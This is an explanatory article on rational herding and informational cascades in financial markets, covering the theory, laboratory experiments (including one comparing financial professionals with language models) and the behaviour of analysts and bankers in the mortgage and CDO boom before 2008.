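# Herding in financial markets: rational-herding theory and the analysts and bankers of the years before 2008

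## What herding is and when it can be rational

Herding, in economics, is the tendency of people to make the same choice because they have seen others make it. Writers on financial manias were treating investors as an irrational crowd long before 1936, when John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a beauty contest in which the judges vote for whoever they expect the other judges to choose. Most of the formal theory is much more recent. In the early 1990s economists began to build models of rational herding, in which each person looks at what others have done, weighs it sensibly and copies them, sometimes against their own information. Rational herding is one possible explanation of why so many well-trained people backed the same bad mortgage investments before the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008.

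### Intentional and spurious herding

*Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001), a survey published by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), offers a working test for herding, which compares an investor's decision with the one she would have made without knowing what others had decided. She herds if she would have invested but doesn't because others have declined, or if she would have stayed out but invests because others have.

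Suppose a fund manager has researched an emerging market and plans to buy. She then learns that several rival funds looked at the same market and passed, so she drops the plan. This is intentional herding, because the decisions of others changed hers. Bikhchandani and Sharma contrast it with spurious herding, in which people act alike only because they have the same news or face the same constraints. In their example, interest rates rise suddenly, shares become less attractive, and investors everywhere cut their holdings at about the same time. On a chart this would look like intentional herding, but the investors were all responding to the rise in rates rather than to each other's decisions.

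Investment restrictions can make trading records even more misleading. For example, a country may bar its residents from investing abroad, while foreigners can invest both there and at home. If interest rates fall in the foreigners' own country and they respond by buying shares and bonds from the residents, the foreigners will look like a herd of buyers and the residents like a herd of sellers, though every investor may have decided independently.

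Economists want to tell spurious herding from intentional herding because spurious herding is efficient, in that people make good use of what they know within the limits they face, while intentional herding may not be. This is hard because trading records show only what investors did, and the test depends on what they would otherwise have done. Bikhchandani and Sharma allow that it may even be impossible. *Herding, Momentum, and Reversal in China's A-Share Market* (2026) nonetheless still distinguishes between traders who infer information from one another and traders who move in the same direction because of public signals or common constraints.

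Some researchers define herding more broadly. Hirshleifer and Teoh (2003), in *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets*, include any similarity of behaviour that arises from people interacting, even obeying under threat of punishment or following fashion, but exclude what they call "mere clustering". Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, define a herd as any outcome in which everybody acts alike from some point on. By that definition, people who could see all of each other's information and rightly came to agree would still be a herd. The counterfactual test is narrower and suits the crisis better, since analysts and bankers are suspected of acting against what they themselves thought.

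### What "rational" means here

A person herds rationally if copying others is her best choice given what she knows and what she stands to gain or lose. In most of the models, she also uses Bayes' rule to update her beliefs on new evidence. She can still be wrong, and her choice may not be good for anyone else. A fund manager, for example, may copy others to keep her job rather than to earn the most for her clients.

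Bikhchandani and Sharma show how sensible investors can make the same mistake. In their example, 20 of 100 investors think an emerging market is worth entering and 80 do not, and each knows only her own opinion. If they pooled their opinions, they would stay out. But they decide one after another, and the first few happen to be among the 20. Some of the doubters see these early purchases, reasonably take them as evidence and buy too. Their purchases persuade others, until most of the 100 have invested. When the investment turns out badly, they all leave, which may start a herd in the opposite direction.

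Devenow and Welch (1996), in *Rational herding in financial economics*, compare this approach with two others. The psychological view is the furthest from it and holds that investors follow one another blindly, "like lemmings". If that were a full explanation, clear-headed investors should be able to make large profits at the others' expense. The near-rational view lies in between. It holds that because gathering and processing information is costly, people save effort with rules of thumb, such as buying whatever has recently gone up, and more careful investors cannot fully offset the effect by trading. The line between near-rational and rational behavior is blurred, because, as Bikhchandani and Sharma point out, buying recent winners could be rational if prices take time to absorb news.

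The psychological view of herding is better known to the public. In November 2008 Queen Elizabeth II asked at the London School of Economics why nobody had noticed the crisis coming. Besley and Hennessy (2009) signed the British Academy's reply, *The Global Financial Crisis*, for a forum of economists, officials and journalists. They wrote of a "psychology of denial" and "the psychology of herding", but also observed that everyone had seemed to be doing their own job properly, and often well by the usual measures, which is close to what a rational-herding theorist would say. *Financial markets as a Le Bonian crowd during boom-and-bust episodes* (2025), which starts from the crowd psychology of Gustave Le Bon, also accepts that herding can be rational for an individual under uncertainty, and treats the resulting price swings as the irrational part.

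Hirshleifer and Teoh complain that journalists and practitioners are too quick to infer irrational herding from waves of takeovers or overpriced technology shares. Investors may be reacting to information that the researcher has missed, and even reasonable forecasts often prove wrong because nobody has perfect foresight. A large shared loss is therefore not proof of herding, whether irrational or rational.

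### Why copying can be the best choice

Together, the two surveys give four main causes of rational herding. The first is information. Other people may know something that an individual does not, and their actions reveal part of it. In an informational cascade, this evidence outweighs any one person's private information. The second is reputation, because a professional whose ability is in doubt may look worse if she fails alone than if others fail with her. The third is pay, because a manager whose bonus depends on beating her peers or an index takes a risk whenever she departs from them. The fourth is direct payoff effects, where each person who takes an action changes its value to everyone else.

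Devenow and Welch sort these into three groups because they treat reputation and pay together, as problems between a principal, who owns the money, and an agent, who decides what to do with it. Bikhchandani and Sharma treat reputation and pay separately. They also mention a simple taste for conformity but do not pursue it.

The standard example of a direct payoff effect is a bank run. A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and makes loans that it cannot sell quickly at a high price (Diamond 2007, *Banks and Liquidity Creation*). It can pay everyone if only a few customers want their money, but if many do, it has to raise cash from its long-term investments early and at a loss, and those at the back of the queue may get nothing. So depositors should withdraw if they expect the others to, and otherwise leave their money in. This account comes from Diamond and Dybvig's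 1983 paper, *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, which showed that the same deposit contract has more than one equilibrium (a state in which nobody gains by changing course alone), and that a run is one of them.

In a bank run, withdrawals harm the remaining depositors directly, even if they reveal nothing about the quality of the bank's loans. In herding from information, earlier buyers do not change the investment's value, only what later buyers believe about it. Bikhchandani and Sharma set direct payoff effects aside because they do not consider them an important cause of herding in financial markets. They accept that such effects are significant in bank runs and in the formation of markets, but treat both as separate subjects. That seems fair for fund managers choosing shares, but less safe for banks, whose survival can depend on how many other banks are in trouble. The boundary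 is also unclear. Hirshleifer and Teoh class reputational herding as a kind of payoff effect, because how a manager's failure looks depends on who failed with her.

### The people and the securities

Fund managers invest other people's money. Sell-side analysts publish forecasts and recommendations about companies. According to *Analyzing Analyst Recommendations*, a notice to investors from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), these analysts typically work for brokers, and many of the popular ones work for firms that also sell banking services to the companies they cover. Credit raters, at agencies such as Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, grade debt by its risk of default, with AAA as the top grade. The bankers most relevant here worked at the securities firms that assembled and sold mortgage investments.

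A mortgage-backed security (MBS) is a claim on the payments from a large pool of home loans. Bankers cut each pool into slices called tranches. The top tranche is paid first and the bottom one takes the first losses, so raters could grade the top AAA even where the loans were subprime, meaning loans to borrowers with weak credit. Lower tranches, with grades such as BBB, were harder to sell. According to *The CDO Machine*, a chapter in the 2011 report of the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), bankers created a buyer for them, the collateralised debt obligation (CDO). This was a second pool, filled largely with those lower tranches and cut into tranches of its own, most of which the raters again graded AAA. The raters reasoned that if one BBB security failed, the others probably would not. But borrowers defaulted in many regions at once, and the securities failed together. *Collateral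 Damage* (Cordell, Huang and Williams, 2012) counted 727 CDOs of this type, issued between 1999 and 2007 with a face value of $641 billion, and estimated eventual write-downs of $420 billion, or 65%. In April 2009, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported, the IMF put write-downs on all kinds of credit at $4.054 trillion for 2007 to 2010, including $2.712 trillion on assets that originated in the United States. The IMF's total was partly a forecast.

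### The argument to be tested

The theory and the history can be used to argue, from four premises, that analysts and bankers stayed with the crowd in the years before 2008 because doing so paid well and because work that would prove right in the long run earned them little.

1. Some insiders had private grounds for doubt.
2. Going along served them better than acting on the doubt.
3. Their employers paid them before anyone knew the long-run results.
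4. These incentives, and not a sincere shared mistake, explain the losses.

Incentives can explain why people suppressed their doubts only if they had doubts, which is the first premise. Cordell and colleagues point to a 2005 study by the investment bank Lehman Brothers, which found that new BBB tranches of subprime securities risked a downgrade if house price growth slowed to 5%. The CDOs made from such tranches were even more fragile. Cordell and colleagues calculate that losses of about 8% on the underlying mortgages would wipe out the BBB tranches, and the CDOs with them. In early 2007 the consensus forecast was a loss of 3% to 5%, so the CDOs could become worthless if losses were 1.5 to 2.5 times what people expected. The Lehman study is evidence that somebody inside a bank had calculated the risk. But its warning applied only if house price growth slowed, so a reader who expected no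 slowdown could accept the findings and still buy.

The second premise can only apply to people in ordinary posts at banks, brokers and rating agencies, who could not bet against the housing market for themselves and might have lost business or standing by speaking up. The hedge fund managers John Paulson and Michael Burry acted on their doubts and earned billions by making that bet, and one of the people who wrote the Lehman study reportedly went to work for Paulson. On the third premise, the FCIC found that the firms that packaged, sold and rated CDOs took fees based on the dollar volume sold, and that for the bankers "volume equaled fees equaled bonuses". A former head of the CDO desk at the investment bank Merrill Lynch told the commission that he did not track how the CDOs performed after underwriting them.

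The fourth premise could be false even if all of that is true. Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012), in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, blame distorted beliefs about house prices rather than distorted incentives. They argue mainly against the claim that insiders knowingly cheated outsiders, which the herding argument does not require. Their evidence still counts against the herding argument, because the mortgage firms kept large stakes in the market and their losses nearly brought down the financial system in 2008. The FCIC criticized fees but likewise concluded that the big CDO arrangers had "believed their own models" when they kept the tranches that seemed safest.

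Herding could also produce a sincere mistake. A banker who privately had doubts, but saw every competitor buying and concluded that they must know better, would meet Bikhchandani and Sharma's test for herding and would honestly believe that the investment was sound. Proof of herding would therefore not establish the fourth premise. That would take evidence that people still had doubts but stayed in the market because of pay or reputation.

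## How informational cascades work

A banker who sets aside her doubts because every competitor is buying is drawing a conclusion from their actions. Three economics papers published in 1992 examined when that conclusion is sensible and how a crowd of sensible people can still be wrong. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) described the informational cascade, in which each person rationally takes the same action whatever her private signal (imperfect information that only she has). *A simple model of herd behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) independently reached much the same result, and a paper by Welch alone applied the idea to the sale of new shares.

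### Three investors in a queue

Bikhchandani and Sharma restate the model with investors. An investment will be worth either +1 or −1 compared with the next best use of the money, with equal probability. Investors decide one after another whether to invest, in an order they do not choose. Each has one private signal, good or bad, that is correct with probability p, which is between one half and one. Investors' errors are independent of one another. Everyone can see what earlier investors did, but not their signals.

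In the model, the price stays the same however many people invest. The model therefore doesn't fit most share trading, where early purchases raise the price for later buyers, but it does fit a new share issue sold at a set price, or a factory built in a country with a fixed exchange rate.

Suppose each signal is correct with probability p = 0.7. Angela goes first and has only her own signal. By Bayes' rule, a good signal makes the chance that the investment is good 70%, and a bad signal makes it 30%. She therefore invests if her signal is good and declines if it is bad, so everyone after her can infer her signal from her choice.

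Suppose she invests. Bob now has two signals, hers and his own. If his is also good, the chance of a good investment is p² / (p² + (1 − p)²), or about 84%, and he invests. If his is bad, the two signals cancel out, the chance is back at 50%, and he flips a coin.

Suppose Bob invests too, and Claire, who is third, has a bad signal. She knows that Angela's signal was good. Bob's probably was, though he may have had a bad one and flipped heads. To weigh all this up, Claire compares how likely the whole sequence would be in each case:

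- If the investment is good, Angela gets a good signal with probability p, Bob invests with probability (1 + p)/2, and Claire gets a bad signal with probability 1 − p.
- If it is bad, the same three probabilities are 1 − p, (2 − p)/2 and p.

Most of the terms cancel, leaving odds of 1 + p to 2 − p. The chance that the investment is good is therefore (1 + p)/3, which is 57% when p is 0.7. This chance is more than half for any p above one half, so Claire invests even though her own evidence is against it.

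Claire would also have invested with a good signal, so David, the fourth in line, learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position as she was, so he invests too, and so does everyone after him. If Angela and Bob had both refused, the same reasoning would have started a cascade of refusals. If they had made opposite choices, Claire would have known that one had a good signal and the other a bad one, and she would have followed her own signal, as Angela did. In general, an investor ignores her own signal if and only if one choice leads the other by two or more among the people before her.

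### How often the crowd is wrong

A lead of two can first appear only after an even number of decisions, so it is easiest to consider the investors in pairs. A pair does not start a cascade only if its members choose differently. This requires opposite signals, which have probability 2p(1 − p), and a coin flip that makes the second investor choose differently from the first, which has probability 1/2. The probability of no cascade after one pair is therefore p − p², and after n people, with n even, it is (p − p²)^(n/2).

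The probability that no cascade has started falls very fast as more people decide. Even when p is barely above one half, so that signals are almost worthless, it is about 6% after four people and below 0.1% after ten.

The chance of a wrong cascade takes one more step. Say the investment is good. A pair starts a cascade of refusals if both signals are bad, or if the first is bad, the second is good and the coin comes up for refusal. Together these have probability (1 − p)(2 − p)/2. Pairs that settle nothing just pass the question on, so the chance that the eventual cascade is wrong is that figure divided by the chance that a pair settles the matter at all:

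(1 − p)(2 − p) / [2(1 − p + p²)]

The table compares this result with the results for an investor who sees no one else's choices and for a majority vote on 100 pooled signals, where a coin flip breaks ties.

| Chance that a signal is correct (p) | Lone investor wrong | Eventual cascade wrong | Vote on 100 pooled signals wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 45% | 43% | 16% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 37% | 2% |
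| 0.7 | 30% | 25% | under 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 6% | under 0.01% |

Watching the crowd helps only a little. When each investor's private signal has a 70% chance of being correct (p = 0.7), it cuts the error rate from 30% to 25%, whereas pooling the signals of 100 investors could nearly eliminate errors.

The exact figures depend on the assumption that a tied investor flips a coin. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' 2024 survey of the field, she follows her own signal instead. Bob's choice then always reveals his signal, and the chance of a wrong cascade at p = 0.7 falls to about 16%, though pooling all the investors' signals would still do far better.

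### What a cascade wastes

When Claire joins the crowd, her choice doesn't reveal her signal to David and everyone after him. Economists call this an information externality. To illustrate its effect, Bikhchandani and Sharma imagine investors who care as much about everyone else's returns as about their own. An altruistic Bob would never flip a coin, because following his signal tells the others what it was. An altruistic Claire with a bad signal would refuse to invest, even though she would expect to earn more by investing, because refusing is the only way to pass on what she knows. This holds if at least two people come after her and signals are not nearly perfect. If the second to the tenth investors all behaved like this, the other 90 would have ten signals to go on, but ordinary investors have no reason to give up their own expected returns to help those who come later.

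Because so few signals count, it matters a great deal which come first. Four signals in the order good, good, bad, bad start a cascade of investing, while the same signals in the order bad, bad, good, good start a cascade of refusals. Anyone who could see all four would be undecided in either case. If the order is good, bad, bad, good, the outcome depends on Bob's coin toss.

New share issues nearly fit this set-up, because US law requires the company to offer every share at one price. In Welch's model, a few early refusals can make the whole sale fail. An issuer facing buyers with weak signals therefore does best to set the price just low enough that even a discouraged buyer will buy, which may be one reason new shares so often sell for less than they turn out to be worth. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a study of the Tel Aviv exchange by Amihud, Hauser and Kirsh, who found that investors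 either heavily oversubscribed new issues or left them undersubscribed, with almost nothing in between. Cascades would produce this pattern, although buyers who had all read the same discouraging prospectus would also act alike.

A slightly better-informed leader can make the group's decisions worse. Suppose Angela's signal is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%. Bob and everyone after him will then follow her even when their own signals disagree. Their choices all depend on her signal, so they are wrong 29% of the time instead of 25%. Bikhchandani and colleagues showed in 1992 that everyone from the third person on would be better off if the leader knew slightly less than they did, because Bob would then follow his own signal. Some courts seem to have understood the problem. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of the ancient Hebrews, voted in reverse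 order of seniority.

### Why cascades break easily

Long cascades are weaker evidence than they look. At p = 0.7, the chance that an investment is good is about 75% after the two investments that start a cascade, compared with 70% after a single favorable private signal. Nothing that happens later in the queue raises the 75%, so a rational investor knows that being thousandth in the queue gives her no more reason for confidence than being third.

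Suppose an unfavourable public report arrives, slightly less reliable than a private signal. The next investor still invests if her own signal is good. But if it is bad, her signal and the report together outweigh the evidence from Angela's and Bob's decisions, and she refuses. Her choice depends on her private signal again, so the cascade ends. At p = 0.7, a report that is right only 57% of the time would be enough to end it, however many people had already invested.

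For the same reason, a little public news can help a lot. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that with p at 0.75 and no public news, the crowd is in the correct cascade by the thousandth person 81% of the time. An average of one public signal per thousand people raises this to 86%, and ten raise it to 98%. News that comes before anyone has acted is less certain to help. If it is slightly more accurate than a private signal, everyone follows it from the start and ignores their own signal.

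A crowd can change direction even when the right choice has not changed. In another of their examples, there is a 5% chance that the right choice changes after the hundredth person. People know that it might have changed but not whether it has, so the next person goes back to her own signal and the process starts again. The probability that the crowd reverses itself is more than 9.35%, nearly twice the probability that the right choice changes.

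This fragility helps distinguish cascades from other kinds of conformity. When people conform because dissenters suffer, or because a product becomes more useful as more people have it, each new member makes the crowd harder to shift. So if bankers kept buying mortgage securities through a run of clearly bad public news, a simple cascade would not explain their behavior.

### Changing the assumptions

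Theorists have spent thirty years working out which of the model's simplifying assumptions matter. One important assumption is that investors can only say yes or no. If each person instead named a figure between 0 and 1 as her estimate of the chance of success, and earned more the closer she was, Claire's bad signal would show up as a lower figure. Everyone would learn it, and no cascade could start. But Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that cascades return if the scale stops at 0.75, because once the earlier figures are encouraging enough, everybody names 0.75 whatever her signal. An investor who wants the highest expected return is in much the same position, since she will buy either nothing or as much as she is allowed. The obstacle is different in Banerjee's model, where investors can pick any point on a line but only the exact right one pays, so they gain nothing by choosing a point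 slightly closer to their own signal than a predecessor's.

The signals in the queue are also limited in strength, with none more reliable than p. Smith and Sørensen showed in 2000 that the crowd can stay wrong permanently only if signals have such a limit. If signals can be arbitrarily strong, somebody will eventually get one strong enough to override the crowd, however long it has been wrong, and her dissent will inform the people behind her.

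It is hard to say whether a model with a ceiling on signal strength is more realistic than one without. Bikhchandani and colleagues treat the choice as largely a matter of convenience, because no data could distinguish a market where decisive signals are extremely rare from one where they never occur. In some models without a ceiling, the crowd is certain to reach the correct choice eventually, but the average wait is infinite.

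In the basic model, signals are free. If research costs anything, only Angela will do any. Bob will copy her, because paying for his own signal would not improve his chance of being right. Claire knows this, so she doesn't pay for research either. At p = 0.7, each investor then has a 30% chance of being wrong, the same as if she had done her own research and ignored the others, but now they are all right or all wrong together.

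Real investors can also wait. In a model that Zhang published in 1997, each investor knows how reliable her own signal is but not how reliable the others' signals are. Delay is costly, and those with the best signals have the least to gain from watching others. Everyone therefore holds back, for a long time, until the best-informed investor moves. The rest then copy her at once, all relying on her single signal.

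In Chamley and Gale's (1994) model, investors are equally well informed. Only some people get a chance to invest, and more of them do when conditions are good, so having the chance is itself a mildly good sign. Each person would rather wait and see how many others invest if everyone else is about to act, but would rather invest at once if everyone else is waiting, so people decide at random whether to delay. By luck, many may invest early and set off a boom, or very few may, which the others take as bad news. Both models produce sudden swings in investment that would be hard to trace to any event outside the market.

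Finally, few people can see everything that others have done. A cascade doesn't require a full view of the queue, since Claire would make the same decision if she knew only how far investments were ahead of refusals. But seeing only part of the record can make matters worse. Guarino, Harmgart and Huck studied a case where people see how many others have invested but not how many have declined, and don't know their own place in the queue. A cascade of refusals can't start, because nobody sees the refusals. In a large population, a cascade of investing almost always starts, whether the investment is good or bad. Something similar may happen in financial markets, where completed deals are public but a bank that considered a deal and declined it usually doesn't say so.

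People who cannot see what others did have to use their own signals, so their choices give new information to those who come later. Bikhchandani and colleagues call them "sacrificial lambs" because they go without the help that everyone else gets. Acemoglu and co-authors showed that the others almost certainly end up choosing correctly even if lambs become very rare, with the hundredth person having a one in 100 chance of being one, the thousandth a one in 1,000 chance, and so on.

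All of this assumes that people reason well about one another. Someone who forgets that most of the crowd was copying will treat a thousand purchases as a thousand separate opinions. In a model by Bohren, people who make this mistake badly enough grow increasingly certain, sometimes of the wrong thing, and the herd becomes harder to break the longer it lasts. The rational investor, by contrast, is 75% sure and knows how little evidence she has. Bankers who were very confident in 2006 because everyone agreed with them would fit Bohren's model better than the original one.

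### What happens in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt published the best-known test of the theory in 1997. They used two urns, one with two light balls for every dark one and the other with the reverse, and chose one without telling their subjects which. A single draw therefore pointed to the right urn two times in three. Each subject in turn drew a ball privately, heard the earlier guesses, guessed which urn it was and earned money for being right. The early guesses leaned far enough one way to start a cascade in 56 rounds, and a cascade formed in 41 of them.

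A subject in a cascade experiment can make the rational choice without reasoning her way to it. In *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, Huck and Oechssler (1999) tested experimentally whether people in cascades were updating by Bayes' rule and found little sign of it. The rule "follow your own signal" explained their data much better.

A row of identical guesses may not be a cascade, because each subject might have dissented if her signal had been a little stronger. Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, dealt with this by eliciting subjects' beliefs as well as their choices, and by giving them signals of varying strength instead of light or dark balls. Researchers who have only trading records cannot elicit traders' beliefs or control the signals they receive.

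Most evidence suggests that people copy others too little. In 2010, Weizsäcker pooled 13 experiments and looked at situations where subjects would have earned most by following others against their own signals. On average, they earned 53% of what they could have, hardly more than if they had chosen at random. People who stick to their own signals in this way lower their own earnings but help those who choose after them, who see more signals. Bikhchandani and colleagues still expect cascades to form among such people, but with more information behind them. The tendency to copy too little makes it harder to explain the mortgage boom by information alone. If people usually give their own evidence too much weight, bankers who disregarded theirs may well have had some other motive.

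Results from students guessing about urns may not apply to bankers. Alevy, Haigh and List ran a similar game with professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade and a control group of students, and collected more than 1,500 decisions. The professionals were better at judging how informative the earlier choices were, and they behaved the same whether the game involved gains or losses. But Bikhchandani and colleagues cite the study as evidence that professionals also tend to follow other people's mistakes over their own signals.

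The most recent work is more favorable to imitation. In *Learning Through Imitation*, Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026) had people make repeated decisions from a public set of data. Some saw only the data, while others also saw what the rest of their group had done. In theory, seeing those choices should not have helped, since everyone had the same data, but the people who saw them chose the best action more often. The cascade model assumes that people always draw the right conclusion from what they see, so copying can only pass on information. Real people make mistakes with the information they have, and copying can correct some of them.

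## Whether a moving price stops the herd

The price stayed fixed for Angela, Bob and Claire, but in most share trading a late buyer pays a higher price because earlier purchases revealed good news. Romano (2009), in *Informational Cascades in Financial Economics*, calls this the most relevant criticism of the standard herding models. If the criticism is right, cascades should hardly ever form in a market with a flexible price.

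### What Bob does when the price has moved

Bikhchandani and Sharma put the same queue into a simple stock market. The asset is again worth +1 or −1 with equal probability. A market maker (a dealer who quotes a price and trades with whoever comes) sets the price at the asset's expected value given all public information, and competition from other market makers keeps it there. The price therefore starts at 0. For simplicity, buyers and sellers face the same price.

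Take p = 0.7 again, and suppose Angela has a good signal and buys. Everyone can infer her signal, so the price rises to 2p − 1, or 0.4. Bob then follows his own signal. If it is bad, it cancels hers out, so he values the asset at 0 and won't pay 0.4 for it. If it is good, he values the asset at (2p − 1) / (p² + (1 − p)²), or about 0.69, and buys.

If Bob buys, the price goes to 0.69. With a fixed price, Claire would now buy even with a bad signal. With a moving price, a bad signal brings her estimate back down to 0.4, well below the price, so she sells. A good signal raises it to 0.85, so she buys. Everyone after her also follows their own signal, because the price already includes everything that the earlier trades revealed, and only that signal can make the asset look cheap or expensive to them. Every trade therefore reveals a signal, no cascade starts, and the price moves towards the true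 value.

The market makers lose money to people like Claire. They stay in business because other people trade for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, such as needing cash.

The argument assumes that the market maker learns as much from each trade as the traders do, that trading is free, and that people act in a fixed order. Theorists have dropped each of these assumptions and found that herding returns, but the resulting herds differ considerably in how much they can distort prices.

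### When traders know more than the market maker

Avery and Zemsky published the objection and the best-known reply to it in the same 1998 paper. In their model, there may or may not be news about the asset. Traders with private signals know when there is, but the market maker doesn't.

Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, describe a version with numbers from a laboratory experiment by Cipriani and Guarino. The asset is worth 50 unless there is news, which has a 15% probability. If there is news, the asset is worth either 0 or 100, 95% of traders have a signal that is right 70% of the time, and the rest trade at random.

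Suppose there is news and the first two traders buy. The next informed trader knows that both very probably had good signals. The market maker thinks there is only a 14% chance that any given trader is informed, so by Hansen and Lee's formula he raises the price only to about 58. Even if the informed trader's own signal is bad, she values the asset at about 69, so she buys, though she would have sold if she had traded first.

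In Romano's account, the herd doesn't last. A run of purchases is evidence that there is news, and as the market maker realises this, he moves the price until private signals matter again. This kind of herding happens only while the price is moving slowly, and Romano concludes that it cannot produce a bubble or a crash.

To get a bubble, Avery and Zemsky also made people unsure how good the traders' information was. Some traders know the asset's true value and others have only a weak signal, but nobody knows how many there are of each. In their simulation, news is rare, but when it comes most traders are probably well informed. When a run of purchases begins, the market maker at first attributes it to chance and barely moves the price, so traders with weak signals start buying regardless of their signals. Then he realises that there must be news, assumes that the buyers are well informed,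 and raises the price almost to its maximum. At that price the traders with weak signals stop buying. If they make up most of the market, trading mostly stops, the market maker infers that the buyers knew very little, and the price drops back to about where it began.

The mistake is large while it lasts, even though nobody has behaved foolishly. But Chamley pointed out, and Romano repeats, that the bubble requires both an unlikely state of the market and a particular sequence of traders. The price also still converges to the true value in the long run. Avery and Zemsky showed that a rational bubble can happen, but they did not show that bubbles usually happen this way.

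### Signals about extreme outcomes

Park and Sabourian (2011) found that traders can herd even without this extra uncertainty about news or one another if the asset has three possible values instead of two. Park and Sgroi (2016), in *Herding and Contrarian Behavior in Financial Markets*, illustrate this with a financial firm whose main competitor has just gone bankrupt. The firm may win the competitor's customers, be in trouble too because it made the same mistakes, or be unaffected.

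Suppose the firm's shares are worth 125 if it thrives, 100 if it is unaffected and 75 if it is in trouble, with each outcome equally likely. The price is then 100. An investor has a signal that she would get 50% of the time if the firm is in trouble, 40% if it will thrive and 10% if it is unaffected. She can be fairly sure that something big is coming, and is slightly more inclined to think it is bad than good. She values the shares at 97.5 and sells.

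Suppose she had arrived later, after so many purchases that everybody had ruled out trouble. If the market still considers the other two outcomes equally likely, the price is 112.5. But her signal is four times as likely if the firm will thrive as if it is unaffected, so she values the shares at 120 and buys. Other traders' purchases have turned her from a seller into a buyer, even though the price fully reflects those purchases.

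Park and Sabourian call this signal U-shaped because it is more likely when the asset's value is very high or very low than when it is in the middle. A hill-shaped signal is most likely when the value is in the middle. A trader with a hill-shaped signal expects little change, so she tends to act as a contrarian, selling after a big rise and buying after a big fall. Traders whose signals point steadily in one direction never switch between buying and selling.

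In this model, information still reaches the price during a herd because people with clear signals go on trading on them. But herding can make prices more volatile. Romano, discussing a 2006 draft, notes that orders move the price more during a herd than they would if traders ignored what others had done. So the model may help explain violent swings, but it is less useful for explaining a price that stays wrong for years. Park and Sgroi also cite a simulation by Boortz and co-authors, who concluded that a model of this type could not fully explain herding during the 2008 crisis.

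### Costly trading and free timing

A cost of trading can do more lasting harm. In Angela's market, the price is 0.97 once the public has evidence equal to five more good signals than bad ones. A trader with another good signal would then value the asset at 0.99, and one with a bad signal at 0.93. If each trade costs 0.05, neither would gain enough to cover the cost, so nobody with a signal trades and no more signals are revealed. There is a 1.4% chance that the asset is really worth −1, in which case the price is wrong by almost the full range of possible values and further trading won't correct it.

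In Lee's 1998 model, people can also choose when to trade, and they pay a fixed cost the first time. Those with weak signals wait, so their information builds up without others seeing it. When somebody with a strong signal then trades against the prevailing view, the people who were waiting all respond at once, and the price may collapse. Lee called this an informational avalanche.

Part of this appealing picture of a crash depends on the odd assumption that Lee's market maker cannot change the price within a round of trading, even while orders are pouring in. Romano points out that a fully rational market maker would adjust the price, and the huge burst of trading would probably not occur. Lee's mechanism can also produce a boom as easily as a crash. In her own 2007 model, Romano let the market maker adjust the price normally and made the trading cost a percentage of the price. Because that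 cost is close to zero when the price is very low, cascades form mainly when prices are high, and they are more likely to end in a crash than in a sudden boom.

Décamps and Lovo showed that a similar standstill can occur without trading costs if traders dislike risk more than market makers do. Once the public is nearly certain of an asset's value, a trader who holds too much of it sells to reduce her risk, whatever her signal is. Because her sale depends only on her portfolio, others learn nothing from it about the asset's value. The result also depends on traders having to trade in fixed amounts and on what they owned at the start.

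In *On the Robustness of Herds*, Chari and Kehoe (2002) keep the moving price but let people choose when to act instead of assigning them a fixed order. Everyone owns a project and can invest in it, sell it or buy a second one. Each person can act only once, and waiting reduces their return. One person at a time receives a signal, and the rest watch what she does.

If the first person buys, everyone still without a signal may invest immediately. They would prefer to wait if they could count on learning more. But if everyone else is investing now, there will be no later decisions to learn from, and waiting loses money. So they all invest on very little evidence. If signals were public, they would wait until more had arrived.

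Here people herd into starting projects rather than into bidding up a price. The price can be reasonable given what is known, and the harm is that people stop gathering information too early. The result also requires that decisions are irreversible and that the loss from waiting is neither too small nor too large. Irreversibility may not fit shares, which people can resell in seconds, but it fits a bank's 30-year loan better.

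### Tests with moving prices

Cipriani and Guarino tested whether a moving price prevents herding in a 2005 experiment with undergraduates. Cascades formed when the price was fixed but not when it moved. About 73% of decisions were rational by the theory's standard, and herding accounted for a minority of the rest. Subjects often declined to trade, or ignored their own signals and traded against the market.

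Drehmann, Oechssler and Roider (2005) found much the same with subjects who chose between two assets, A and B, knowing that only one would pay anything. The moving price again prevented herding. But when A was expensive, many subjects bought B even though their own signal and the earlier trades both favored A. The researchers suggest that subjects didn't trust the people before them to have acted sensibly.

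In 2009 Cipriani and Guarino repeated the exercise with 32 professionals from financial institutions in London, in four groups of eight. In one version, the participants and the market maker all knew that there was news, so copying was never profitable. The other version used the numbers given earlier, with a 15% chance of news, so copying was sometimes profitable. The table gives the results as Hansen and Lee report them, along with the results they got when they repeated the experiment on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.

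| Decision | Professionals, news certain | Professionals, news uncertain | Language models, news certain | Language models, news uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow own signal | 45.7% | 50.9% | 61.0% | 97.4% |
| Follow one signal, stay out on the other | 19.6% | 20.1% | 29.5% | 2.6% |
| Buy, or sell, whatever the signal | 19.0% | 12.0% | 9.4% | 0% |
| Stay out whatever the signal | 12.3% | 16.5% | 0.1% | 0% |
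| Trade against both signals | 3.4% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |

People who trade the same way whatever signal they receive could be following the crowd or going against it. Using a simulation to separate the two, Hansen and Lee estimated that the professionals herded in about 5% of decisions when herding was never profitable and 6% when it sometimes was, while contrarian trades fell from 9% to 2%. In the version where herding was sometimes profitable, it would have been the most profitable choice in more than a third of the decisions. The professionals' behavior changed in the direction that Avery and Zemsky predicted, but they missed most of the profit available from herding.

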